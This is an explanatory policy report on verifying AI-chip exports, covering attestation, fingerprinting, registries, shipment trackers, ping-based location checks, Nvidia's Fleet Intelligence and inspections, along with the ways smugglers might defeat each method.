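| Secret key with a manufacturer's certificate | Anyone who can send the chip a message and get a reply | Yes | Someone extracts the key |
| Physical fingerprint | Anyone who can run a test on the chip and has its earlier results | Yes | The chip's behaviour drifts, or someone learns to imitate it |

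Nvidia puts the label, with its number and a bar code, on the back of the card. A guide from NVIDIA (2023) explains how to read the same number without opening the server. Nvidia's software displays it when the server is running, and so do some management controllers, which are small separate computers for remote maintenance. An inspector who compares the number on the label with the one on the screen would notice if someone had swapped the labels of two working cards.

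According to Nvidia's software manual, some boards carry several GPUs that share one serial number, so a registry also needs a number for each GPU. Nvidia stores two such numbers. Neither is secret, so a server's owner, who controls its software, could make it display the number of a chip that has already gone to China.

### How attestation works

A secret key solves this problem because the chip can show that it has the key without revealing it. Each H100 holds a pair of keys. It uses the secret one to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the public one, which cannot produce them. To attest to its identity, the chip goes through an exchange with a verifier:

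1. The verifier sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip combines the challenge with a summary of its firmware (its built-in software) and signs the result with its secret key.
3. The chip returns the signed report with its certificate, in which Nvidia vouches that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
4. The verifier checks Nvidia's signature on the certificate and asks Nvidia whether it has since revoked it. It then checks the chip's signature and confirms that the report contains the right challenge.

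A recorded earlier reply would fail because it would contain an old challenge. A registry of each chip's public key could then match the reply to one entry.

Nvidia runs a service that does these checks. It presents the service mainly as a way for customers to confirm that hardware is genuine before they trust it with sensitive data, but an export inspector could use the same exchange. The non-working replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed this check because they could not sign anything. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors check serial numbers first and then use attestation, which takes more time, to confirm the result.

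Attestation shows that a particular chip, or someone with its key, has just answered a challenge. It doesn't show who owns the chip. It also doesn't show where the chip is, because a computer in Malaysia could forward the challenge to a chip in China, though timing the reply can help detect this. The H100 was the first Nvidia chip with full attestation, so inspectors could not rely on it for the A100s that Chinese buyers still pay high prices for.

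The greatest danger is that someone extracts the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting it the main security issue for remote location checks. Nvidia did not design its system to withstand advanced attacks by people who physically have the chip, and a smuggler can work on a chip for as long as they like. Laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser microscopes might reach the key.

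Since every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat such an attack 10,000 times. A flaw in the chips' shared firmware would be much worse, because one discovery might expose every key. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely such a flaw is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-funded physical attackers as an unsolved problem.

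### Fingerprints without a stored key

Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying chips by these differences, which would leave a smuggler no key to extract.

Their test program makes the many processing units on a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records it as the fingerprint. If the fingerprint were always the same, a cheat could record it and send it again later, so the program also takes a seed, a number that changes the conditions of the race. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. A verifier would later send one of the unused seeds and compare the chip's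 answer with the stored one, then never use that seed again.

Tee and Happel rented 24 of Nvidia's H200s and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of every ten runs as the stored results and the other two as later checks. The stored result closest to a check came from the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran two checks and used the better match, they identified the right chip every time. Guessing would have been right about 4 per cent of the time, so the differences between the chips are real.

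But 24 chips form only 276 pairs, while the chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 form about 17 trillion. The test can't show how often two chips in a stock that large would be too alike to tell apart. The test also involved picking the closest match among the 24 chips, and there is always a closest match. An inspector has to decide whether a chip is the registered one or a substitute from outside the registry, and the headline accuracy doesn't measure how often a substitute would pass.

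Tee and Happel also say they don't know whether fingerprints survive years of use, transport or changes in temperature. They add that no one has ruled out that a determined attacker could simulate a chip or speed up the program. They developed the program largely by trial and error, because Nvidia keeps the details of its chips private.

Recording the fingerprints would also take time. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, so at eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, the factory would need about 100 minutes for each chip. That is reasonable for a product that costs more than $20,000. But unlike public keys, the stored answers would have to stay secret, because anyone who stole them could answer the checks for every chip on the list.

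Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide a little evidence on stability in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They measured how long each of the 170 processing units in a rented RTX 5090 took to reach memory, about once a minute for six hours, while the card ran at full load. The pattern barely changed, but six hours is a very short part of a chip's life. They also report telling two cards apart with 100 per cent accuracy, but these were different models, one with 170 units and the other with 188. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the method can distinguish two cards of the same model.

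For now, a registry would have to rely on keys. Fingerprints might later provide a second check if someone stole a chip's key.

### One chip, three owners

The chip registry that CNAS proposed would require owners to report the chips they possess, transfer or decommission, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the registry to nuclear material accountancy and judges it feasible in the near term.

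Suppose Nvidia sells a new H200 to an American server maker. The server maker sells it to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a cloud company in Malaysia. A registry could follow the chip like this:

| Event | Who reports | What the registry records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture | Nvidia | Serial number, stored number and public key |
| First sale | Nvidia and the server maker | First owner, and the server that now contains the chip |
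| Second sale | Server maker and reseller | Second owner, export licence if required, warehouse address |
| Third sale | Reseller and cloud company | Third owner, data-centre address |
| Repair | Cloud company and repairer | Which chip came out and which went in |
| Scrapping | Cloud company and a witness | Date and proof of destruction |

The first entry is the easiest to get right, because so few factories make these chips. It need not be expensive either, since a few extra dollars would hardly matter for an H200. Infineon, a German chipmaker, worked out in 2020 that doing the final programming and testing in secure rooms would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. It decided instead to put a secret key in each chip at the factory, so that customers could confirm where the chip came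 from without a paper trail.

The buyer and seller both report each sale so that the registry can compare their reports. If the reseller reports selling 800 chips and the cloud company reports receiving 700, someone has to explain the other 100. If the reseller sells a chip without reporting it, the reseller remains the registered owner and will have to produce the chip at the next stocktake. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a diverted chip. That would give an honest reseller a strong reason to report the sale promptly and find out who the buyer is. It would do less to deter a shell company, whose owners can close it and open another.

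The registry should also look for duplicates, where two owners claim the same chip or one number is reported at two sites. This check misses fraud when only one of the two chips is reported. If smugglers put a copied label on a dummy in Malaysia and send the real chip to China, the registry receives only the report from Malaysia. The fraud would be discovered only if the real chip came to official notice in some other way, perhaps when its new owner sent it for repair. Attestation gives inspectors a better chance of detecting the fraud, because they can test whether the machine in Malaysia can sign a challenge.

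Inspectors would not need to challenge every chip. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, a random check of 20 would find at least one missing chip about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^20). If only one in a hundred were missing, the same check would find one about 18 per cent of the time, and inspectors would have to check about 230 chips for a 90 per cent chance. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a company that has emptied its data centre than one that sells a few chips now and then.

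Owners could hide occasional sales by reporting working chips as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year. At that rate, owners would replace about 47,000 a year of the 10.4 million AI chips that Nvidia was expected to sell in 2025 and 2026. To prevent false reports, somebody would have to watch each broken chip being destroyed. The registry would also have to cancel the chip's certificate. Maarten Bron of the electronics company Keysight warns in Semiconductor Engineering that someone who recovered the identifiers from discarded hardware could, in theory, give another processor a false identity.

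A registry would also need to include chips already in use. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to find existing stockpiles at home and abroad before chips spread to more small owners. Registering these chips would depend on owners declaring what they hold, which buyers of smuggled chips won't do.

### How a registry compares with nuclear item accounting

A registry would track chips much as the IAEA tracks fuel assemblies, and inspectors would have to confirm that each chip matches its label. Sending a chip a challenge and checking its response is arguably a better test than pointing a radiation detector at a fuel assembly, because it distinguishes one genuine chip from another.

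An intact seal is evidence that nothing was disturbed between inspections, but attestation only identifies a chip at the moment it is checked. A chip that signs one challenge in January and another in June could have been anywhere in between. A verifier can compensate by sending challenges over the internet every day, at almost no cost. The IAEA can't identify fuel assemblies this way.

Inspectors could seal servers as well. If the rate at the supercomputing centre is typical, technicians in a data centre with 1,000 servers and 8,000 chips would break about 36 seals a year to replace chips. They would break many more to replace fans, cables and memory. Seals therefore work better for chips in storage, which cannot answer a challenge, than for chips in use.

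The larger difference is legal. Nuclear operators report their material because of a treaty, but no treaty obliges Malaysia to make a cloud company report its chips.

### Foreign resales and paper trails

In the example, the sale from Singapore to Malaysia is the hardest to police. BIS could require reports from Nvidia and the server maker, which need its permission for many exports. The reseller is harder to reach. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, that supply a much larger and looser network of small resellers around the world.

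BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but American prosecutors usually need another government to hand over a suspect. To check a reseller's reports, officials must see its accounts and perhaps its warehouse, which also requires local cooperation.

BIS also can't simply hold Nvidia responsible for what resellers do with its chips. Under current rules, a manufacturer is liable only if it knew that the reseller meant to divert them. It must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts, but a well-forged end-user statement may show no warning signs. *The Closing Window* suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and letting them rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would shorten the chain of owners, though small companies might not welcome it.

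Without a registry, officials have to trace chips through documents. Avellar and Grunewald explain how an auditor would do this for a random sample. The auditor first checks whether the parties and quantities match across the export licence, purchase order, invoice and American export filing. She then reviews the carrier's tracking data and the air waybill or bill of lading, which record what the carrier moved and for whom. Finally, she looks for the shipment in the receiving warehouse's records.

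Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low and would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Documents can be false, as the leases in the Super Micro case allegedly were, and companies can hide their owners.

BIS's own records are similarly limited, because licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many it still has. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but BIS does require them from foreign data centres in its validated end-user programme, which lets approved sites import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Those sites must also report twice a year, so a small part of a registry already exists.

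### Trackers in the boxes

A location tracker can follow a shipment even when its documents are false and its chips are switched off. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* reports that the government had not officially confirmed the practice.

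American investigators have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, according to BusinessDay. Five people in the server trade told Reuters that they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, but not who had installed them or where. The American Bazaar describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Some trackers are the size of a smartphone, according to Fortune (2025).

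Hiding trackers in several places makes sense because smugglers repack servers. In the Super Micro case, a tracker on the original box would have shown the route only as far as the logistics firm that allegedly moved the servers into unmarked boxes. A tracker inside the server could have shown the rest of the route to China, unless someone found it or its battery ran out.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it doesn't install secret trackers in its products, and Dell said it didn't know of any government trackers in its shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. Reason adds that agents need either a warrant or the company's consent. That requirement and the work of hiding each device by hand would make it hard to track every shipment.

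Investigators also have to suspect a shipment before they can put a tracker in it. Tim Fist, who co-wrote CNAS's 2023 paper on smuggling, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which chips abroad to investigate first. He argued that checking chips' locations remotely would help the agency separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look.

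## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

A remote check is useful to BIS only if it works even when the chip's owner is lying. BIS therefore can't rely on satellite positioning or internet addresses, because the owner can tamper with both.

Satellite positioning is the more precise of the two. A receiver for the American system, GPS, compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites and calculates its own position, to within about 3 metres in good conditions. The signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* adds that metal and radio interference inside the building also disrupt the signals, and that a leading AI chip has little room for extra hardware.

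Even a strong GPS signal may be false. Civilian GPS is unencrypted, and an ordinary receiver can't distinguish a satellite's signal from a good imitation. In 2013 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the deception. Another team faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. The US military has an encrypted version, but commercial data centres can't use it.

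Networks use a number called an IP address to deliver data to a computer. Internet providers use particular addresses in particular places, so an address usually reveals which country the computer is in. But anyone who sends traffic through a computer abroad, as millions of people do to watch foreign television, appears to have that computer's address.

IAPS thinks this kind of evidence may be enough to check a closely supervised company that would lose a great deal if regulators caught it cheating, but it is not enough to check smugglers.

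### Timing the reply

Ping-based location verification measures how quickly a chip replies to a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from somewhere near the server.

The most practical description is an unsigned memo based partly on interviews with seven professors. It is also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A check along the lines it proposes would work like this:

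1. The server that holds the chip connects to a landmark, and the chip identifies itself with the certificate it received at the factory.
2. The landmark sends a fresh random challenge and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key, and the server sends back the signature.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. It repeats the measurement, typically about 20 times, and keeps the fastest reply.
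6. Other landmarks do the same, and the system combines their results to find the area where the chip could be.
7. The system repeats the whole check over hours or days before it reports a problem.

Only the landmark's clock matters, so an owner gains nothing by setting the server's clock wrong. The signature matters because most AI chips can't use the internet by themselves and rely on the server's main processor to pass messages to and from them. Timing an unsigned reply would show only how far away the server was. A signed reply shows that the challenge reached the chip, or at least its key, before the clock stopped.

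The landmark then calculates the greatest distance the chip could be from it:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The factor of one half accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and a chip replies in 1 ms. At fibre speed, the chip is within ½ × 1 ms × 200 km/ms = 100 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not reply that fast.

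| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply in fibre | Fastest possible reply in a vacuum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,400 km | 14 ms | 9 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

The 1 ms reply proves that the chip isn't in China, but not that it's in Singapore. A 100 km radius also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so a reseller could have moved the chip across the border to Johor Bahru undetected.

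### Why delay makes a chip look farther away

Real replies are slower than the ones in the table because data waits at busy points in the network and the chip takes time to sign its reply. At fibre speed, each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated distance.

Internet traffic can also take indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm and Munich, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

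All of these delays increase the calculated maximum distance. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 8 ms to reply to the landmark in Singapore, the measurement shows only that the chip is within 800 km, although the real distance is 300 km. Congestion can therefore make an honest owner look suspicious, but it can't make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it is in Singapore. The landmark keeps the fastest of its 20 measurements rather than the average because the fastest reply contains the least delay and so gives the tightest limit.

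A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location. A reply that takes 30 ms could equally come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore on a bad connection. For this reason, Alpay and Alpay call reply time one-sided evidence.

The check is therefore much better at confirming that a chip is somewhere permitted than at finding one that has gone missing. Export enforcement mostly needs the confirmation. BIS only has to know that a chip can't be shown to be outside China, not whether it is in Shenzhen or Shanghai. IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough for this purpose. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each, because they are far from the restricted countries. Much of East Asia would need one for each major city.

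### Fibre speed or light speed?

The assumed maximum signal speed greatly affects the size of the area where a chip could be. IAPS illustrates the method with recorded delays to a landmark in Osaka. From Tokyo, the average one-way time was 4.665 ms, so at fibre speed a chip there would be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. From Shanghai, the average was 24.24 ms, which gives a radius of 4,848 km. That circle covers Japan and most of China, so the measurement couldn't rule out that the chip was in China, and officials would have reason to investigate.

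At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip does less well:

4.665 × 300 = 1,400 km

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so it falls just inside the circle. The honest chip in Tokyo would fail the stricter test.

IAPS tried the calculation with real delays and concluded that chips that are where their owners say they are might fail the vacuum test more than half the time. The fibre limit produces fewer false alarms, but it assumes that the reply travels through ordinary fibre. A determined owner might find a faster route, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

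The obvious remedy is to add landmarks. The Osaka example assumes that Tokyo has no landmark. If it had one, a chip there could reply within a millisecond or two and easily pass either test. Thailand would need its own landmark, because a chip in Bangkok could not pass the vacuum-limit test from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so that test can rule out Hainan only if a reply arrives within about 13 ms. A reply from Bangkok takes at least 14 ms through fibre.

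The system can also narrow the area by learning how the network normally behaves. The landmarks' positions are known, so they can time messages among themselves and record which delays go with which distances. For each delay, the memo proposes setting a maximum distance that covers about 95 per cent of these observations. This maximum is a statistical estimate, not a physical limit, so it will sometimes be too small. If each landmark's estimate is too small 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one estimate in a group of five will be too small about 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^5). The memo therefore favours a way of combining measurements that still works when some of the estimates are wrong.

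### How accurate is it?

Most of the evidence comes from locating ordinary computers. The memo cites a European study that used 80 landmarks and had a median error of less than 100 km, and an American study that used 450 landmarks and was similarly precise. A median error of 100 km means that half of the estimates were off by more than that. IAPS cites a method with a median error below 10 km, but it needed excellent landmark coverage.

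Alpay and Alpay tested the idea on servers with rented AI chips. Their landmarks were public measuring devices, mostly from a worldwide network called RIPE Atlas.

| Server tested | Landmarks used | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server with a B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed data centre |
| Server with a V100, an older chip | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed data centre |
| Server in Sofia, Bulgaria | 30 | Within 3,168 km of one landmark |

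Distance to the nearest landmark explains much of the difference. One landmark got a reply from the B200's server in 0.79 ms, which put the server within 79 km. The V100 had no landmark that close, and its tightest limit was 298 km. In Sofia the test ruled out nine distant cities, including New York and Mumbai, but it couldn't rule out Reykjavik.

The tests also ran into two problems that an official system would face. In Sofia, only 30 of the 48 landmarks got a measurement, although nobody was trying to hide the server. In the B200 test, a 169th device recorded an impossibly fast reply from far away, presumably because its registered position was wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded that result because it conflicted with all the others. A government would need landmarks whose positions had been confirmed.

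These results are encouraging for telling distant countries apart, but they don't show that the complete system works, because the replies came from the servers' network connections and not from signatures made by the chips. Alpay and Alpay identified the chips separately, by fingerprinting. The closest thing to a complete test is a prototype for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald report that it worked, but describe it as rudimentary and give no figures for its accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which thousands of chips belonging to many owners responded to checks for months.

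### What would it cost?

The chips already contain the hardware they need to communicate and sign, so Nvidia would mainly have to write new firmware. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think this would be much work.

IAPS estimates that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald expect the firmware alone to cost about that much, and landmarks to cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They cite the IAPS report for these figures, although its total is far lower.

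The number of landmarks may explain part of the gap. IAPS very tentatively estimates that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty servers would cost $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years, which roughly fits IAPS's total. AI Frontiers reports research suggesting that good accuracy worldwide would require just under 500 landmarks. At the same prices, running 500 would cost $1 million to $3.3 million a year, which reaches only the bottom of Avellar and Grunewald's range.

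Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, comes to only about $2 per chip when spread over the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. None of these estimates seems to include the cost of officials to follow up suspicious results, which might well be more than the cost of the landmarks.

The check should reveal little about an owner's business. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that a landmark can determine only a chip's rough location, not what work the chip is doing.

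### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia already offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects information from AI chips around the world. Converge Digest (2026) reported in May that the service had become generally available and was free to owners of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Nvidia presents it mainly as a way for companies to find overheated, faulty or underused chips.

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can inspect it, and says the agent can read data but can't change the server's settings. The agent collects two kinds of data and sends them to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can see them on a dashboard.

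The first kind describes the machine. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, it includes each GPU's serial number and unique identifier, and the server's public and private IP addresses. The second kind is telemetry, a continuous stream of measurements such as temperature, power use and memory errors. Neither list includes a satellite position or the delay to a landmark.

TechSpot nevertheless described the service as showing the physical location of GPUs. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", each corresponding to a site. In version 1.1, the customer created the zones and assigned servers to them, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. The agent now does this. That is convenient for a company that wants to find its own servers, but a government would want evidence that doesn't depend on software under the company's control. The public IP address is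 the only item on Nvidia's list that gives much indication of location, and it has the weaknesses already described.

Nvidia measures one relevant delay, which is how long machine data take to reach its systems. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.5 added these figures to help monitor performance and solve technical problems. The notes don't mention landmarks or a timed signature from the GPU, so the figures can't serve as a location check.

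The service also uses attestation. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent sends a signed report from the GPU to Nvidia, which returns a pass or a fail. This works only on newer chips:

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
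| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Successor to Blackwell | Yes | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and newer chips, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, although the Hopper-generation H100 is also capable of attestation. For the H200s that BIS may now license for China, the service would show whatever serial number the server's software reported, with no signature to verify it.

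Serial numbers can be wrong even without dishonesty. In version 1.3 of the service, Nvidia fixed a fault that had made it list duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. A registry that searched for duplicates would have raised false alarms about the chips' owners.

### Who controls the reporting?

Customers choose whether to install the agent, which runs on servers they control. Nvidia's *Architecture* page lists sending data to a remote service as optional, so a company can keep the results to itself. When it announced the service, Nvidia said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia's terms now require neoclouds, the companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, but nothing in the chip enforces this.

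Nvidia runs the cloud service, holds the reference values for the firmware and decides whether a chip passes. Since version 1.5, it has also supplied digitally signed inventory reports. A company could give one to a regulator, who could then be sure that nobody had edited it since Nvidia signed it, but the signature wouldn't make the agent's original data any more reliable.

If an agent stops reporting, the dashboard shows when Nvidia's service last received data from it. This could be the most useful feature for a regulator, because 5,000 servers that all stopped reporting in the same week would be hard to overlook. But Nvidia would have to share the information, and the servers would have to have been enrolled. A buyer who plans to send servers straight to China can avoid leaving this record by never installing the agent.

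Nvidia may add a real location check. Avellar and Grunewald write that the company has confirmed it is developing one that measures delays to its own servers, and that it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. That would add the missing measurement, but the company that sells the chips would also run the servers used as landmarks. A government might want to run some of its own.

### Chips that don't answer

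A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips therefore can't be checked between export and installation, while they are in lorries, aircraft and warehouses. Most of the known smuggling happened during that period. In the Super Micro case, for example, the servers were boxed, so no landmark could have tracked them.

Supporters of location checks can reply that a chip is useless in its box, so the buyer in China must eventually switch it on. If the chip responds to a landmark, its response will be too slow to show that it is somewhere permitted. If it doesn't respond, it goes on a list of chips that have been sold but haven't responded. Either way, officials learn which company bought it.

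A chip may fail to respond for many innocent reasons, though. Most data centres have firewalls that block unexpected messages, so owners would have to change their settings before a landmark could reach their chips. Networks also fail, servers wait in storage while builders finish a data centre, and some owners keep their most sensitive machines off the internet.

The number of chips that don't respond would help to distinguish these cases. If most of Company-1's roughly 80,000 chips had never responded to a landmark, a phone call to ask why would have been a reasonable first step, months before anyone needed to inspect the servers in person. A reseller with 20 unresponsive cards is much harder to judge, because a landmark gets no response whether the cards are sitting on a shelf or being smuggled in a suitcase. The memo would require owners to report sales and scrapped chips, which would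 at least narrow down the explanations.

A tougher approach, which IAPS and the memo both discuss, is to design chips that slow down or stop working if they can't confirm their location. Mobile networks can already do something similar by refusing to connect a phone that its owner has reported stolen. But a phone is of little use without a network, whereas an AI chip can work without any outside connection. The chip itself would therefore have to enforce the rule, and a smuggler could take the hardware apart. The memo recommends waiting to use this approach until engineers have thoroughly tested the accuracy and security of the checks, and says that future chips may need better protection against tampering.

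### False alarms and nearby borders

False alarms are a good reason to wait before acting on a failed check. If a million chips that are where they should be were checked every day and 1 per cent failed because of ordinary network trouble, there would be 10,000 false alarms a day. If the system reported only chips that failed three days running, and each day's result were independent, there would be about one a day. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, because a damaged cable or a badly configured firewall can affect a whole data centre for a week. Officials could recognise some of these faults because every chip in the building would fail at once. But if the chips shut down automatically, the owner would lose the use of the data centre before anyone could explain the fault.

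It can also be hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so at fibre speed, a landmark on Taiwan's west coast might need a reply within 1.3 ms to rule out the Chinese mainland. IAPS gives another difficult case, Gdansk in Poland and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. The memo proposes putting more landmarks near such borders. It would also let data centres there add an antenna for authenticated satellite signals, which Europe's Galileo system provides and which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS. The owner would have to agree to install the antenna.

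The strait between Singapore and Malaysia is far too narrow for timing to show which country a chip is in. This matters a good deal if a licence names one data centre or a registry is supposed to show the correct address, but not if BIS only wants to keep chips out of China.

### Keys, landmarks and determined opponents

The method depends on two things staying secure, one of which is the chip's secret key. If someone extracted the key, a computer near the landmark could answer for the chip, and its fast replies would make the chip appear to be nearby.

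The other is the landmarks, because anyone who took control of one could make it report false times. IAPS cites a study in which false reports from a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. That would be enough to confuse Qingdao, in China, with Seoul, about 600 km away, but not with Singapore. The memo suggests spreading landmarks across many providers and countries, running them on protected hardware, and using calculations that tolerate a minority of bad results. Landmarks inside China would be the most exposed, but a system that only confirms that chips are outside China doesn't need them.

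Owners can also interfere with the timing. Delaying a chip's replies enlarges the area where it could be, which may hide its true location but also prevents the landmark from confirming that it is somewhere permitted. AI Frontiers points out that an area covering half the world would itself be suspicious. Making a chip appear closer to the landmark than it is takes more skill and money, and IAPS accepts that a capable state could probably deceive the system some of the time.

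How much this matters depends on whom the check is meant to stop. IAPS compares it to a spam filter, which is worth having because it blocks crude messages, even though it misses clever ones. The comparison seems fair for the brokers and shell companies in most of the known cases, who relied on false paperwork and relabelled boxes. The check would be less likely to stop a Chinese state laboratory, which could keep its smuggled chips offline and wouldn't care if an American official noticed that they had stopped responding. But it might still expose the company that bought the chips for the laboratory, which would make the next batch harder to get.

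Honest owners might even want the check. O'Gara and colleagues suggest it would give owners a cheap way to prove they still have their chips, and the United States might then be less inclined to extend its controls to more countries. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia that could prove every day that its chips were not in China would have a strong argument for being allowed to buy more.

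## How do inspections compare with remote checks?

Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could start inspecting AI chips in person immediately, provided that inspectors can get into the data centres. Inspections don't have to wait for new firmware or landmark servers. Inspectors can also examine chips that a landmark can't reach because they are switched off, offline or still in their boxes. But every visit costs money and requires access to the site.

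### A visit, a video call or a chip in the post

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an on-site inspection would work. Beforehand, the company sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, records of the chips' arrival and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the records and read the serial numbers of a random sample. They take timestamped photographs and write a report, which BIS can use when it considers renewing the licence.

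An inspection shows that particular machines were in a particular building on one day. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that a company can fake this, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the escorts' credentials against the names they received earlier, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and make sure the equipment works. Requesting documents just before a visit warns the company that inspectors are coming, so BIS could instead collect them routinely from every site.

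Video inspections are cheaper. In one version, fixed cameras in the data centre send live pictures to an auditor. UN inspectors in Iraq similarly used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. For chips, each camera would be in view of at least one other and would hold a secret key, so that the auditor could confirm which camera had sent the pictures. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so a cheat would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

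In the other version, an employee walks through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a certain rack or hold up a code she has just chosen. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute an AI-generated video, but they prove only that the video is live. An employee in Shenzhen could hold up the code as easily as one in Malaysia, so the auditor would have to judge the location from the view outside the building and from the camera's location data, which the owner may be able to fake.

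In the third method, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, using a carrier such as FedEx or DHL. Staff there would check the chips and send them back, so nobody would have to visit the site. Avellar and Grunewald take this idea from CNAS (2023). They don't expect it to burden owners much, because data centres already replace broken chips. At the rate found at the American supercomputing centre, 0.45 per cent a year, the owners of a million chips would replace about 4,500 annually, so a few hundred requests would add little. BIS could also lend owners a spare. But some boards carry several GPUs, so an owner might have to send more than the one BIS asked for.

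If a chip arrives on time, its owner was able to get hold of it. That doesn't quite prove the chip was in the right country when the request came, since 48 hours is long enough to carry a card from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a suitcase and post it there. But a smuggler who has sold thousands of servers would find this difficult, because he would have to trace the chip and persuade its new owner to lend it back. He would more likely send a different chip with a copied label. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot such substitutes, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

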